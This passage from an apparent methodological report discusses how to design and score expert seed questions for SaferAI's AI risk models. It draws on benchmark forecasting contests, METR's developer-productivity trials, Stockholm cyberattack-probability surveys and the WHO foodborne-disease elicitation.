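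Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a study with no more than 35 target questions and at least a one-day workshop, a guideline they base on experience. A SaferAI model has more than 35 targets. One way to make room for the seeds would be to ask about three levels of AI ability instead of five. The ten nodes would then need 30 estimates, and with 15 seeds the total would be 45, fewer than the panel answers now. The model would show less precisely how each node changes between levels, since the modelers would have to interpolate across wider gaps. That loss seems acceptable, because five levels are of limited use if nobody knows whose estimates to trust.

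A panel can also answer its seeds once and use the resulting weights for several models in the same field. Asking for written reasons only on the targets would save more time. Hanea and Nane note that fatigue weakens concentration toward the end of a session, which is an argument for scattering the seeds among the targets. Asking the seeds first instead would let experts see how they did and adjust before they reach the targets.

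The simulated experts that SaferAI used for the other eight models don't get tired, so an analyst could give them hundreds of seed questions. Only questions settled after the language model's training cutoff would test them fairly. This test would be useful because the simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities than the human experts did, by up to 70 percent, and the comparison does not show which group was closer to the truth.

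### When one node needs two kinds of specialist

Putting machine learning and cyber specialists on one panel for the entry node makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose a machine learning specialist answers ten seeds from her own field and ten about cyberattacks. On the machine learning seeds, her counts are (0, 5, 4, 1) and her calibration score is 0.68. On the cyber seeds, her counts are (3, 2, 3, 2) and her score is 0.014. Pooling all twenty gives counts of (3, 7, 7, 3) and a score of 0.10, which passes a cut-off of 0.05. She passes even though she is overconfident outside her own field, where the entry node requires her to make judgments.

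An expert who recognizes the limits of her knowledge would give wide ranges on the cyber seed questions. She would stay well calibrated but receive a lower information score, which is how the method should treat her. The analyst can distinguish her from an expert who doesn't recognize those limits only by scoring each field separately, so a mixed panel needs enough seed questions from both fields.

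Splitting the node avoids much of this difficulty, because each panel then answers seed questions and estimates quantities only in its own field. The machine learning panel estimates a measurable intermediate quantity, such as the AI system's success rate in a defined intrusion trial, given its benchmark results. The cyber panel then estimates the entry node for several possible values of that rate. Suppose the first panel's combined distribution gives a 20 percent chance of a low success rate, 50 percent of a medium one and 30 percent of a high one, and the second panel's corresponding average estimates of the entry node are 62, 70 and 80 percent. The average for the node is 0.2 × 62 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 80, or about 71 percent.

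Splitting also has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues observe that smaller components are easier to estimate and match to benchmarks, but that a model built from them can miss routes to success that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall judgment. For example, an AI system might help attackers choose better targets, which a trial on a fixed set of networks would not measure. The cyber panel should therefore be told exactly what the trial leaves out before it estimates the node.

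## Seed questions for machine learning panelists

Machine learning specialists can estimate for a risk model what an AI system will be able to do by a given date, how reliably it will do it, and how much of its test performance will carry over to real work. SaferAI's ransomware model needs all three estimates. A forecast for next year depends on which benchmark tasks the best systems will reliably solve by then, and the split version of the entry node starts with a system's success rate in an intrusion trial.

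Benchmarks alone are a poor guide to that last quantity. The OECD found that direct measures of AI often cover narrow tasks and, taken together, do not measure the broader abilities policy makers care about, so it asked computer scientists to judge AI using tests written for humans.

There appears to be no published classical-model study of machine learning experts. The nearest work, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), scores language models instead of people. Equal weighting did well when all the models were strong. Weights based on seed questions helped most when a model was unreliable in only some subjects, because its weight could be reduced in just those subjects. That is a reason to check human panelists' scores on questions about AI's abilities separately from their scores on questions about its real-world effects, though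 language models are weak evidence about human specialists. Specialists' past forecasts about AI, where the outcomes are now known, are better evidence.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The contestants were superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The true score was far out in the upper tail of their distributions. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 did much better. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, and the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell at his 66th. That puts one true answer in each of the middle bins, which is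 the best possible result for two questions.

Reviews disagree about how well machine learning researchers forecast AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters still guessed too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Both cite Steinhardt, but a couple of benchmarks are too few to support a firm conclusion either way.

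A larger tournament shows how the classical model would treat such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the scores AI systems later achieved on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. Domain experts gave 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent, and superforecasters gave 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1. If these are the chances of a score at least that high, all three results were above both groups' medians but inside their 90 percent ranges. A person with either set of forecasts would have counts of (0, 0, 3, 0) and a calibration score of 0.19. The experts gave the actual results at least twice as much probability, but the calibration scores are equal because all three results fall in the same one of the four bins for both groups. Three related questions are too few to show that either group tends to guess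 low.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark based on programming contests. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

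The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but a commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A system with a true success rate of 20 percent would solve five or more about 16 percent of the time. LiveCodeBench Pro also changes its problems regularly, and the institute will settle the question at 33 percent or higher even if later sets are harder. Forecasters therefore have to allow for the chance of a lucky high score with each new model and each new set.

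The panel's question about task lengths had a different problem, which was that METR published a relevant result while the survey was still open. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80 percent time horizon that any system would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the rise that experts had expected by December had already happened,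 and anyone who answered after May 8 could have looked up the result. An analyst using this question as a seed would have to discard either those later answers or the whole question.

Medians also hide the differences between individuals that performance weights depend on. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), describing the same panel, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. This leaves ample scope for seed questions to distinguish between experts. The institute says it looks forward to identifying its most accurate forecasters and seeing what they believe about other topics, which is close to the classical model's reasoning. On at least some questions, panelists state 25% and 75% quantiles as well as a median. An analyst could score those answers by giving each of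 the four bins a probability of one quarter, but the scores would provide little information about the tails, which often matter most in a risk model.

### The 2025 trial of experienced developers

The answer to a question about AI's effect on real work can surprise specialists in the other direction. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI tools. When developers used AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

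While the trial was still running, METR sent outside experts a detailed description of the design and the projects, told them it did not yet know the result, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The forecasts and the outcome were far apart:

| Who estimated | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine learning experts, in advance | 38% shorter |
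| The developers, in advance | 24% shorter |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The machine learning experts' average was almost the same as the economists', so knowing how the models work gave them no visible advantage. But Becker and colleagues asked for single figures, and an answer of "38 percent shorter" does not show whether the expert allowed for a slowdown. Asking for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles would have shown this. It would also have avoided a problem with units. The experts forecast time without AI divided by time with AI, and the researchers later inverted the ratio. As they note, the average of an inverted ratio is generally not the inverse of the average. An analyst can invert each quantile directly, however, and the inverse of the 5% quantile becomes the new 95% quantile.

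The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. But they were wrong about AI's average effect. If experts must estimate that average for a node, a seed question in which they rank tasks would test the wrong skill.

One trial still provides only one seed question, and this trial's result was noisy. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. Even an expert who knew the true effect would have needed a 90 percent range about 30 percentage points wide to allow for chance. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalizing to smaller projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may help more.

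Anyone writing a seed question based on a trial should plan for the kind of failure METR had when it tried to repeat its measurement. The second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones, with both intervals including zero. But 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR published its estimates of the time saved but concluded that they were unreliable and probably too low, so an analyst who had used this experiment as a seed would not have had a reliable answer.

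### Six model seeds

These questions are invented, and "System X" stands for any existing AI system.

"An independent evaluator has run System X on 200 unpublished programming tasks, using the attached instructions, tools and time limit. What percentage did it solve?" The analyst also gives the panel System X's public benchmark results, and uses the first figure the evaluator publishes as the correct answer. The question resembles a node about what a system can do. The seed fails if the evaluator has already shown the result to the system's developer, or if the tasks are so easy that everyone answers close to 100.

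"The evaluator ran System X twenty times on each of 100 tasks. Of the tasks it solved at least once, what percentage did it solve at least nineteen times?" This seed suits a node about reliability, because nineteen out of twenty is the lowest count that meets SaferAI's standard for solving a task, more than nine successes in ten. Chance also affects the result, since a task with a true success rate of 95 percent would fall short of nineteen about a quarter of the time. The rules should cancel the question if System X solves fewer than some minimum number of tasks at least once, perhaps 30, because the percentage would then mean little.

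A third seed question is "On the same 100 tasks, how many percentage points higher will System X score with its developer's harness than with the evaluator's?" The harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and limits during a test. The answer could be negative. The related node is how much of a system's measured ability a ransomware group would get with its own, perhaps clumsier, setup. The developer might refuse to share its harness or revise it partway through, so the evaluator should have a fixed copy before the panel meets.

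"Two reviewers are checking 150 randomly chosen questions from Benchmark Y. In what percentage will both find a fault that could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong?" This question tests whether panelists know how far to trust a score, which matters when a node defines an AI system's ability by a benchmark. The analyst needs to define a fault in writing and make sure the sample is random, because reviewers who check only the questions that models failed will find a much higher share of faults.

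To cover the gap between passing tests and doing usable work, an analyst could ask: "System X wrote 100 changes to open-source programs that passed every automatic test. How many will the programs' maintainers accept without further work?" Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests. Maintainers may judge code more harshly if they know an AI system wrote it, so the organizers should hide its origin. Standards also vary between projects, so the panel needs to know which projects are in the sample.

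The last seed question is about the effect measured in a trial that nobody has published yet: "By what percentage will average completion time change when developers may use System X?" The answer is the main estimate in the first public report. The question resembles an uplift node because both compare people with and without AI. Given METR's experience, the rules should require the analyst to cancel the question if the researchers call their estimate unreliable, and the analyst should decide whether this applies before seeing anyone's answers.

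A count of output would be easier to obtain than a trial result but would resemble the node less. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but notes that others at METR disagree. A panelist could forecast the eightfold figure well but have little idea how much more research was getting done.

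### Answers that expire and tests that stop discriminating

AI results can go out of date quickly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2 to 25 percent within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024. A seed should therefore name an exact model version, and the analyst should collect all the answers within a few days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. These would build a useful public record, but a risk panel that waited two years for its weights would by then be estimating the effects of different AI systems. It is more practical to base seeds on results that evaluators already have and will soon publish.

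Scores also depend on settings that a headline leaves out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, for example, lists a model's date and level of reasoning effort with its result, and requires the model to submit its answer as a Python function. Becker and colleagues similarly note that a model can get stuck because of a fault in its harness, the software around it. If the seed question doesn't specify the setup, panelists have to guess how the test was run, and two well-informed people may give different answers because they imagined different tests.

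A benchmark stops being useful as a seed when the best systems get nearly everything right, because every panelist will then give much the same answer. Specialists can anticipate this. When METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters what evidence would change their forecasts of AI acceleration, both groups thought that above-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would be of little use as evidence, since many already expected systems to max out the benchmark by 2027. Tests on which every system scores zero are no better as seeds. The specialists who review the seeds can catch both problems. If their medians are above 95 percent or below 5 percent, the analyst should look for another question.

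### What laboratory staff may know

Many of the best-informed panelists work for the companies whose systems the seeds are about. Becker and colleagues included staff from leading AI laboratories among their machine learning forecasters. This did no harm because METR ran the trial, and even METR did not yet know the result. OpenAI, by contrast, funded the FrontierMath benchmark and, according to Epoch AI, which runs it, has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Epoch AI kept 48 of the 50 problems in the first version of the hardest tier private. Keeping problems private stops outsiders from looking them up, but a developer's employee could still know how an unreleased model had scored.

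Knowing the answers to a few seed questions can greatly increase an expert's weight without improving his judgment on the target questions. Expert B missed six of ten seeds and had a calibration score of 0.0018. If he had known the answers to three of those six, his counts could have been (1, 4, 3, 2) and his calibration score 0.31, about 170 times as high. He could also have raised his information score by giving very narrow ranges on the questions he knew.

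Panelists with general inside knowledge should stay on the panel, because someone who has worked with unreleased systems may have a better sense of what next year's systems will do. The analyst should instead exclude seed questions whose answers a panelist already knows. Panelists can declare their employers and any access to unpublished results before the analyst picks the seeds. The analyst can then use systems from companies with no one on the panel, or data that the evaluator hasn't shared with anyone. Letting an employee skip the affected questions is a worse solution, because skipped seeds weaken the whole panel's scores.

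### Spreading seeds over different causes

If the answers to many seed questions depend on the general pace of AI progress, a panel has few effective seeds by Calleo's formula. But some useful questions depend on that pace less than others.

| What could surprise the whole panel | Seeds it would affect most |
|---|---|
| Faster or slower AI progress | Best scores or time horizons by a future date |
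| An unusually strong or weak system | Held-back results and reliability for that system |
| The quality of the test setup | Differences between harnesses |
| The care taken by a benchmark's makers | Faults found in an audit |
| How people use AI or judge its work | Trial effects and acceptance by maintainers |

For a panel with 15 seeds, three from each row would be a sensible starting point. The questions should also use different systems. If all six model seeds concerned System X and it turned out to be unexpectedly weak, that could shift five of the six answers in the same way, even if the questions covered different subjects. Using several developers' systems, several evaluators, and audits of benchmarks by different teams reduces this risk.

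Asking for failure rates instead of success rates in half the questions would not make the questions more independent. Suppose progress is faster than a panelist expects on all ten of her seeds, but every answer still falls within her 90 percent range. If every question asks for a success rate, her counts are (0, 0, 10, 0) and her calibration score is about 0.001. If half ask for a failure rate, her counts become (0, 5, 5, 0) and her score rises to 0.55. The rewording would protect a calibrated specialist from a single unlucky surprise, but it would also hide a habit of underestimating AI. The analyst should record which answers faster progress would raise and which it would lower, and check each panelist's errors for that pattern before using the weights.

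## Seed questions for cyber panelists

Cyber specialists estimate the nodes that benchmarks do not cover: how often attackers get into real companies, how far they get before somebody notices, and how often the victim pays. Their field, unlike machine learning, has a few classical-model studies. Most come from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (KTH), where researchers around 2010 were building a numerical model of cyberattacks on electric power companies.

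### Attack probabilities from the Stockholm studies

The model needed many conditional probabilities. Holm (2011), in *A cyber security modeling language*, gives their general form as the probability that a certain attacker can complete a certain step, given the steps already completed and the way the system is built. SaferAI's nodes have the same form, with an AI system added. The Stockholm researchers collected such estimates from academics and professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. About 300 people answered in full across the surveys and interviews, and the researchers scored them with Cooke's method.

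One of these studies, *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012), covered attacks that use a software flaw to run the attacker's program on someone else's machine. It described 24 scenarios with different protections in place, 16 targeting servers and eight targeting clients, the kind of machine an employee uses. The experts' combined estimates of the success rate ranged from 15 to 67 percent for servers and from 43 to 67 percent for clients.

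The highest server estimate is more than four times the lowest. If a question left out the protections, each expert would therefore answer for whatever network they imagined, and some of the apparent disagreement would come from the wording.

Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) also used Cooke's method to estimate how long a tester needs to find a previously unknown flaw in a software product. Working time suits the classical model better than the probability of success. They estimated that two weeks of work gives at least an even chance of finding a serious flaw in each of the 16 types of project they considered. None of the four security measures they varied made a striking difference.

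Cooke took part in a separate American-led study, *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (Ryan, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2012), whose aim was to get starting distributions for the parameters of cyberattack models. Two information security specialists and two specialists in expert judgment wrote the questions and tried them on a small group of experts. The experts then answered the seed and target questions in structured interviews. This division of labor seems worth copying for AI risk, since security specialists know which quantities have been measured and elicitation specialists know how to ask for quantiles.

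In both projects, seed scores could show which experts were well calibrated on the seed questions, but nobody could check whether those experts also gave better attack probabilities.

### How the estimates fed an attack graph

The Stockholm estimates went into the Cyber Security Modeling Language (CySeMoL), a tool for assessing how vulnerable an organization's network is. It uses an attack graph, a map of the steps an attacker could take and how each step enables later ones. Sommestad's thesis, *A framework and theory for cyber security assessments*, describes how separate studies of flaw discovery, server and client attacks, intrusion detection and denial of service supplied parts of the tool. According to KTH, CySeMoL also draws on observation studies.

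A user draws a diagram of the organization's machines, networks and staff and marks which defenses are in place. The tool then runs many simulations. In each one, it randomly picks success or failure for every attack step, using the probability that applies given the defenses present, and traces which machines the attacker can reach. If the attacker reaches a server in 300 of 1,000 runs, the tool puts the probability of reaching that server at 30 percent. A ransomware model with six steps in a row needs only multiplication, but a network needs simulation because it offers many overlapping routes. *A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2014) describes a version with 59 types of attack step and 58 types of defense.

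Each percentage is the chance that one or more professional penetration testers would succeed within a set time. The percentages do not directly measure the chances of success for amateurs, or for a criminal group that gives up and tries another company.

CySeMoL's users need no security expertise, and the tool colors each machine on a scale from green to red. A user who sees yellow, for about 50 percent, cannot tell whether the experts behind it agreed or whether one person held nearly all the weight. Some of the result may not come from experts at all, because if the user does not say whether a defense is present, and the tool has no specific rule for it, the tool defaults to a 50 percent chance that it is. Programming errors can also distort the result. Holm and colleagues report that in an earlier version, switching on one password defense raised the probability of guessing a password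 from 60 to 100 percent, when it should have fallen to zero. Seed questions can't catch such errors, because they test only the experts.

Later modelers have kept relying on experts, often without seed questions. *A Method for Assigning Probability Distributions in Attack Simulation Languages* notes that research on how to set such probabilities is scarce. Redondo, Torres-Barrán and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks*, cite Cooke's book but describe a different safeguard, checking that each expert's own answers are consistent. Suppose an expert gives a 2 percent chance of a harmful attack on a company whose network shows no infections, and a 4 percent chance if it shows one minor infection. Their model implies 7.8 percent for two infections. If the expert answers 20 percent, the analyst asks her to reconsider. This check can expose a mistake or a poorly chosen model,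 but an expert whose answers are all ten times too high could easily pass it.

### A check from a defense exercise

In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) could compare experts' estimates with actual attacks because they surveyed participants in Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise run from Tallinn. Sixteen attackers tried to break into networks that six teams were defending. Before the exercise, fifteen participants estimated the probability of a successful attack in eight scenarios. The scenarios combined three conditions: whether the machine had a certain memory protection, whether the attacker had a user's access to the service, and how severe the flaw was. They gave a single percentage for each scenario and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

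The researchers could observe only one of the eight scenarios, because the machines they monitored were alike on the conditions they had chosen. The estimates and the result were far apart:

| Source | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model fitted to the experts' answers | 80% |
| Range of the fifteen experts | 50 to 99% |
| Observed, 56 of 169 attempts | 33% |
| Observed, lowest and highest of seven systems | 6 and 78% |

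Every expert guessed too high. If the true rate were 80 percent, 169 attempts should have produced about 136 successes, so bad luck can't plausibly explain the shortfall. The attackers came close to the model's figure only against an external firewall, which they breached in seven of nine attempts.

Part of the gap may come from the scenario's assumption that the attackers had a user's access, which they lacked on some of the services. For the matching scenario without access, the experts' average was 52 percent, which is closer to 33 percent but still well above it.

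The meaning of "attack" matters more. The researchers merged alarms less than 30 seconds apart into one attempt if they came from the same attacker against the same service. An expert might instead have counted a whole effort against one machine, including repeated tries and adjustments, as one attack. The success rate would then be 100 percent, since each of the seven systems was compromised at least once. The exercise therefore supports an answer of 33 or 100 percent depending on what counts as one attack, and this was not clear from the questionnaire. SaferAI's entry node also needs a definition of what counts as one attack.

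Holm and colleagues did not use seed questions or scores. They say that Cooke's method needs more detail than their survey collected. They nevertheless conclude that weighting the experts would probably have improved the predictions, mainly because some were closer to the truth than others. This is weak support, because someone will always turn out to have been closest, and the analyst needs to identify that person beforehand. The closest expert, who answered 50 percent, had 13 years of professional experience and a self-rating of 3 out of 5. Many of the others looked better on those two measures, which at least suggests that credentials would have been a poor substitute for seed questions.

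Weighting also could not have removed the shared error, because if every expert answers 50 percent or more, every weighted average of their answers is also at least 50 percent. Asking for ranges might have helped, since an expert with a best guess of 60 percent could still have put her 5% quantile below 33 percent. Some participants asked to answer with distributions instead of single numbers.

An error of this size compounds quickly across the steps of a risk model. If three successive steps each have a true success rate of 33 percent and the experts estimate 80 percent for each, the model gives a 51 percent chance of all three succeeding, when the correct figure is about 4 percent.

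*So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (Holm and Sommestad, 2017) reports a later test with a much lower success rate. Of 1,223 attempts that used unmodified, ready-made tools and followed an automated scanner's suggestions, eight (0.7 percent) succeeded. The earlier estimates concerned more capable attackers and different target machines, so this result does not refute them. But it suggests how much the attacker's skill can matter, and an AI system that supplied some of that skill might help beginners far more than professionals. An uplift question for cyber panelists should therefore always state who the attacker is.

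### Six model seeds

Neither the Stockholm surveys nor the exercise had both seeds and observed results for the targets, since the surveys lacked the results and the exercise lacked the seeds. A panel on AI-assisted attacks can at least begin with seeds that resemble its nodes. The six below are invented, and "System X" again stands for an existing AI system. Their answers are totals and percentages, mostly about defense, so that the question pack would not help an attacker who obtained it.

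| Seed question | Node it resembles |
|---|---|
| How many of the vulnerabilities published in January will Database D list by June 30 as already used in attacks? | Attacks that each group attempts in a year |
| Of the internet-facing devices running the faulty version of Product Y when the fix came out, what percentage still ran it 30 days later? | Gaining entry |
| In Company R's next report, what percentage of ransomware cases with a known entry route began with unpatched software? | Attempts by this route, combined with gaining entry |
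| In Company S's next report, in what percentage of intrusions did the victim's own staff or software raise the first alarm? | Moving through the network |
| Of the ransomware victims that Company T assists next quarter, what percentage will pay? | Getting paid |
| In 100 runs by System X on a simulated company network, what percentage of those that reached stage three also reached stage four? | Moving through the network, with AI |

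The payment question matches the node most closely among the five questions that don't involve AI. Its denominator is companies already hit by ransomware, as the node requires, and someone counts how many of them pay the ransom.

The patching question asks for the share of all devices still unpatched on a fixed day, because an average time to patch can leave out the devices that haven't been patched. Suppose 60 of 100 devices receive the fix after an average of 12 days, and the other 40 still lack it when the scan ends after 90 days. Averaging only the patched devices would give a time to patch of 12 days, even though 40 percent of the devices remain open to attack.

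The question about entry routes can test whether a panelist knows how attackers get in, but the entry node is the percentage of attempts that succeed. The report gives the percentage of successful break-ins that came by one route. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts through unpatched software and 60 percent succeed, while 400 other break-ins happen by other routes. Unpatched software then accounts for 600 of 1,000 incidents, or 60 percent. That share would be the same if attackers had made 2,000 attempts and 30 percent had succeeded, so a panelist could answer the question correctly without knowing how often attempts succeed.

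The count of vulnerabilities is the loosest match. More usable flaws give ransomware groups more chances to attack, but a group's time and staff also limit how often it tries. The analyst should not count severe vulnerabilities instead, even though most databases rate severity. Holm reports that the Stockholm group compared 15 measures built from severity ratings with the time that 41 successful attacks had taken, and found that the ratings alone did not describe a system's security accurately.

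Only the last question involves AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI systems on simulated networks. An unpublished result from these tests would make a good seed if the institute agreed to withhold it until the panel had answered. Panelists would need to know the network's size and defenses, the stages, System X's published benchmark results, and how much computing each run could use, but not how System X got from one stage to the next. The institute would have to release only two counts.

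The question covers only the runs that reached stage three, so it has the same conditional form as the node. This restriction also reduces the sample, so the rules should require cancelling the question if fewer than about 30 runs reach that stage.

A simulated network is also easier to attack than a company's network in some ways. It may have no staff watching for intruders, and System X faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute could reduce this difference by adding active defenders. For an uplift node, it could have people try to attack the same network with and without System X.

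### What incident data leave out

The answers to four of the six questions depend on whether someone noticed an attack or whether a company was willing to talk about it. Holm and colleagues say that most companies do not want to share their security incidents, often because they fear the financial consequences. The published figures therefore cover only the incidents that the report's writers learned about.

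Suppose ransomware hits 100 companies. Forty of them call Company T, and 16 of those pay the ransom. Of the other 60, most restore their own files and only six pay. Company T reports a payment rate of 40 percent, while the true rate is 22 percent. A seed question about what Company T will report has a clear answer, but an expert with an excellent sense of the true rate could miss it badly. The analyst can reduce the problem by stating in the question the size and country of Company T's clients and whether an insurer sent them. Using reports from several companies with different clients also helps, because a panelist then can't do well just by knowing one firm's business.

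Definitions also change between reports. Company R might split "unpatched software" into two categories, start counting attacks on suppliers, or leave out cases whose entry route is unknown. If 30 of 100 cases began with unpatched software and 40 have no known route, the share is 50 percent of the known cases but 30 percent of all cases. The question should quote the definition from the previous report. If the definition changes, the analyst should ask the publisher to calculate the figure under the old one too. If the publisher does not do so and the change is large, the analyst should cancel the question.

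Database counts have a similar weakness. They can rise because software has got worse, because more people (or AI systems) are looking for flaws, or because the staff have cleared a backlog. Specifying the month of publication and the date of the count deals with late entries, but it does not show which of these causes changed the count.

For an AI risk panel, the most serious gap in incident records is that they seldom show whether the attackers used AI. Investigators can study what an intruder did on a network, but the intruder's chatbot conversations are usually stored elsewhere. A panelist can therefore answer every incident question well without knowing what AI contributes.

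Unrecorded use of AI also makes it harder to estimate the success rate without AI. Suppose that attackers get in 60 percent of the time without AI and 75 percent with it, and that half of them already use it. Even if every attempt were recorded, the overall success rate would be 67.5 percent. A specialist who takes this as the rate without AI and adds 15 points for AI will answer 82.5 percent, counting part of the effect twice. Figures from before attackers used AI avoid this problem, but defenses have changed since. Trials are a better source because the organizers decide who has access to AI.

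Seeds built on annual reports can also reward memory. If a share was 31, 34 and 32 percent in the last three reports, a panelist who remembers those figures can give a narrow range around 32 and will usually be right. Printing the past figures in the briefing pack removes this advantage, so the question tests whether a panelist can judge how much the figure is likely to change.

The analyst can also score an artificial panelist whose median is always last year's figure and whose range is based on the size of past changes. The analyst should give it no weight and exclude its answers when setting the background range for the information scores. If it scores as well as the best specialists, the seeds are not measuring much expertise. This comparison works only for figures with a history, so it cannot be used for the first results on a new simulated network.

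A single unexpected event, such as the discovery of a flaw in a widely used product, can also affect the answers to several seed questions about incidents, so the analyst should draw these questions from different calendar quarters, products and countries.

For a panel with 15 seeds, an analyst might use nine on incidents and defenses and six from tests in which the organizers know who used AI. Each group needs its own score as well as a joint one, because a specialist who understands ordinary break-ins but underestimates AI could pass a cut-off of 0.05 on all 15 seeds while failing badly on the six with AI. Six seeds are too few to rank her against a colleague, especially if they all concern systems of the same generation, but a very low score on them is enough reason not to use the joint score to set her weight on the nodes that involve AI.

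## Seed questions for biosecurity panelists

Biosecurity specialists estimate quantities such as the chance that a beginner could learn the necessary laboratory work, how much an AI system would help, how long an outbreak would spread before anyone noticed, and how many people it would harm. Seed questions for cyber panelists can come from incident reports, but there is no public record of AI-assisted biological attacks, and biological attacks without AI are also rare.

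In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to work out common danger thresholds for AI companies, using a risk model with the same basic form as SaferAI's. For cyberattacks, they filled in the model from loss surveys and tests on simulated networks, though they call their values illustrative. They found the evidence on biology too thin to support any number. Seeds for a biosecurity panel therefore have to come from related quantities, such as ordinary outbreaks, laboratory safety records, and trials of how well beginners learn.

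### The World Health Organization's study of foodborne disease

Public health studies have used adjacent quantities as seeds for decades. *SEJ applications* (2022), a list of publications on Cooke's website, has 47 entries under ecosystems and public health, though some studies appear more than once, and only one under information security. The ecosystem and public health entries cover subjects including prion diseases, antibiotic resistance, invasive carp in Lake Erie, and COVID-19 in English primary schools.

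In 2013 and 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) used the classical model in a very large study to estimate how much of various diseases comes from food and how much from water, animals and other sources. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* covers eleven diarrheal diseases, seven other infectious diseases and lead poisoning in 14 regions. According to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, the organizers chose the model partly because it measures experts' performance openly and they could run it on a global scale.

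*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes a study with 72 experts on 134 panels. Panels had thirteen members on average, so the average expert sat on about two dozen. Each panel had 10 to 15 seed questions. One was what rate of a common type of food poisoning the European Food Safety Authority would report for 2012. Others were about the average level of lead in the blood of Nigerian children, or the share of vegetables imported by whichever region imported the largest share. None of these questions would help anyone cause harm, but answering them required experts to reason about disease, diet and exposure in places with patchy data.

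Only 4 of the 72 experts passed, meaning their calibration scores were above 0.05. If all had been well calibrated, about 68 should have passed. In other classical-model studies, 29 percent of experts passed. Aspinall and colleagues blame the working conditions, since the experts answered online in five languages and neither they nor their interviewers had taken part in this kind of study before. The seeds may have contributed too, because a specialist on one parasite has no particular reason to know about vegetable imports. But experts can give wide ranges for questions they know little about, and most of these experts evidently did not do so.

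The panels were much better calibrated than their individual members. Equal weights gave acceptable calibration, but the average information score fell from 1.56 for individual experts to about 0.5 for the combinations. Performance weights raised that average to 1.14, and only one of the 112 panels with distinct membership had a combined distribution that scored below 0.045 for calibration.

Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights on 69 percent of those 112 panels and on 97 percent of the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Both figures have the usual bias toward performance weights, and the 112 panels share so many members that they are equivalent to far fewer than 112 separate tests.

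An AI risk panel of busy specialists who work remotely and have never stated a quantile should expect scores closer to WHO's than to those of a face-to-face study. Training would probably help more than a more sophisticated weighting formula. Researchers in this field have nevertheless kept using the method. In *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, Sapp, Amaya and colleagues (2022) used WHO's approach again for Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Rwanda.

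### A laboratory trial as a source of seeds

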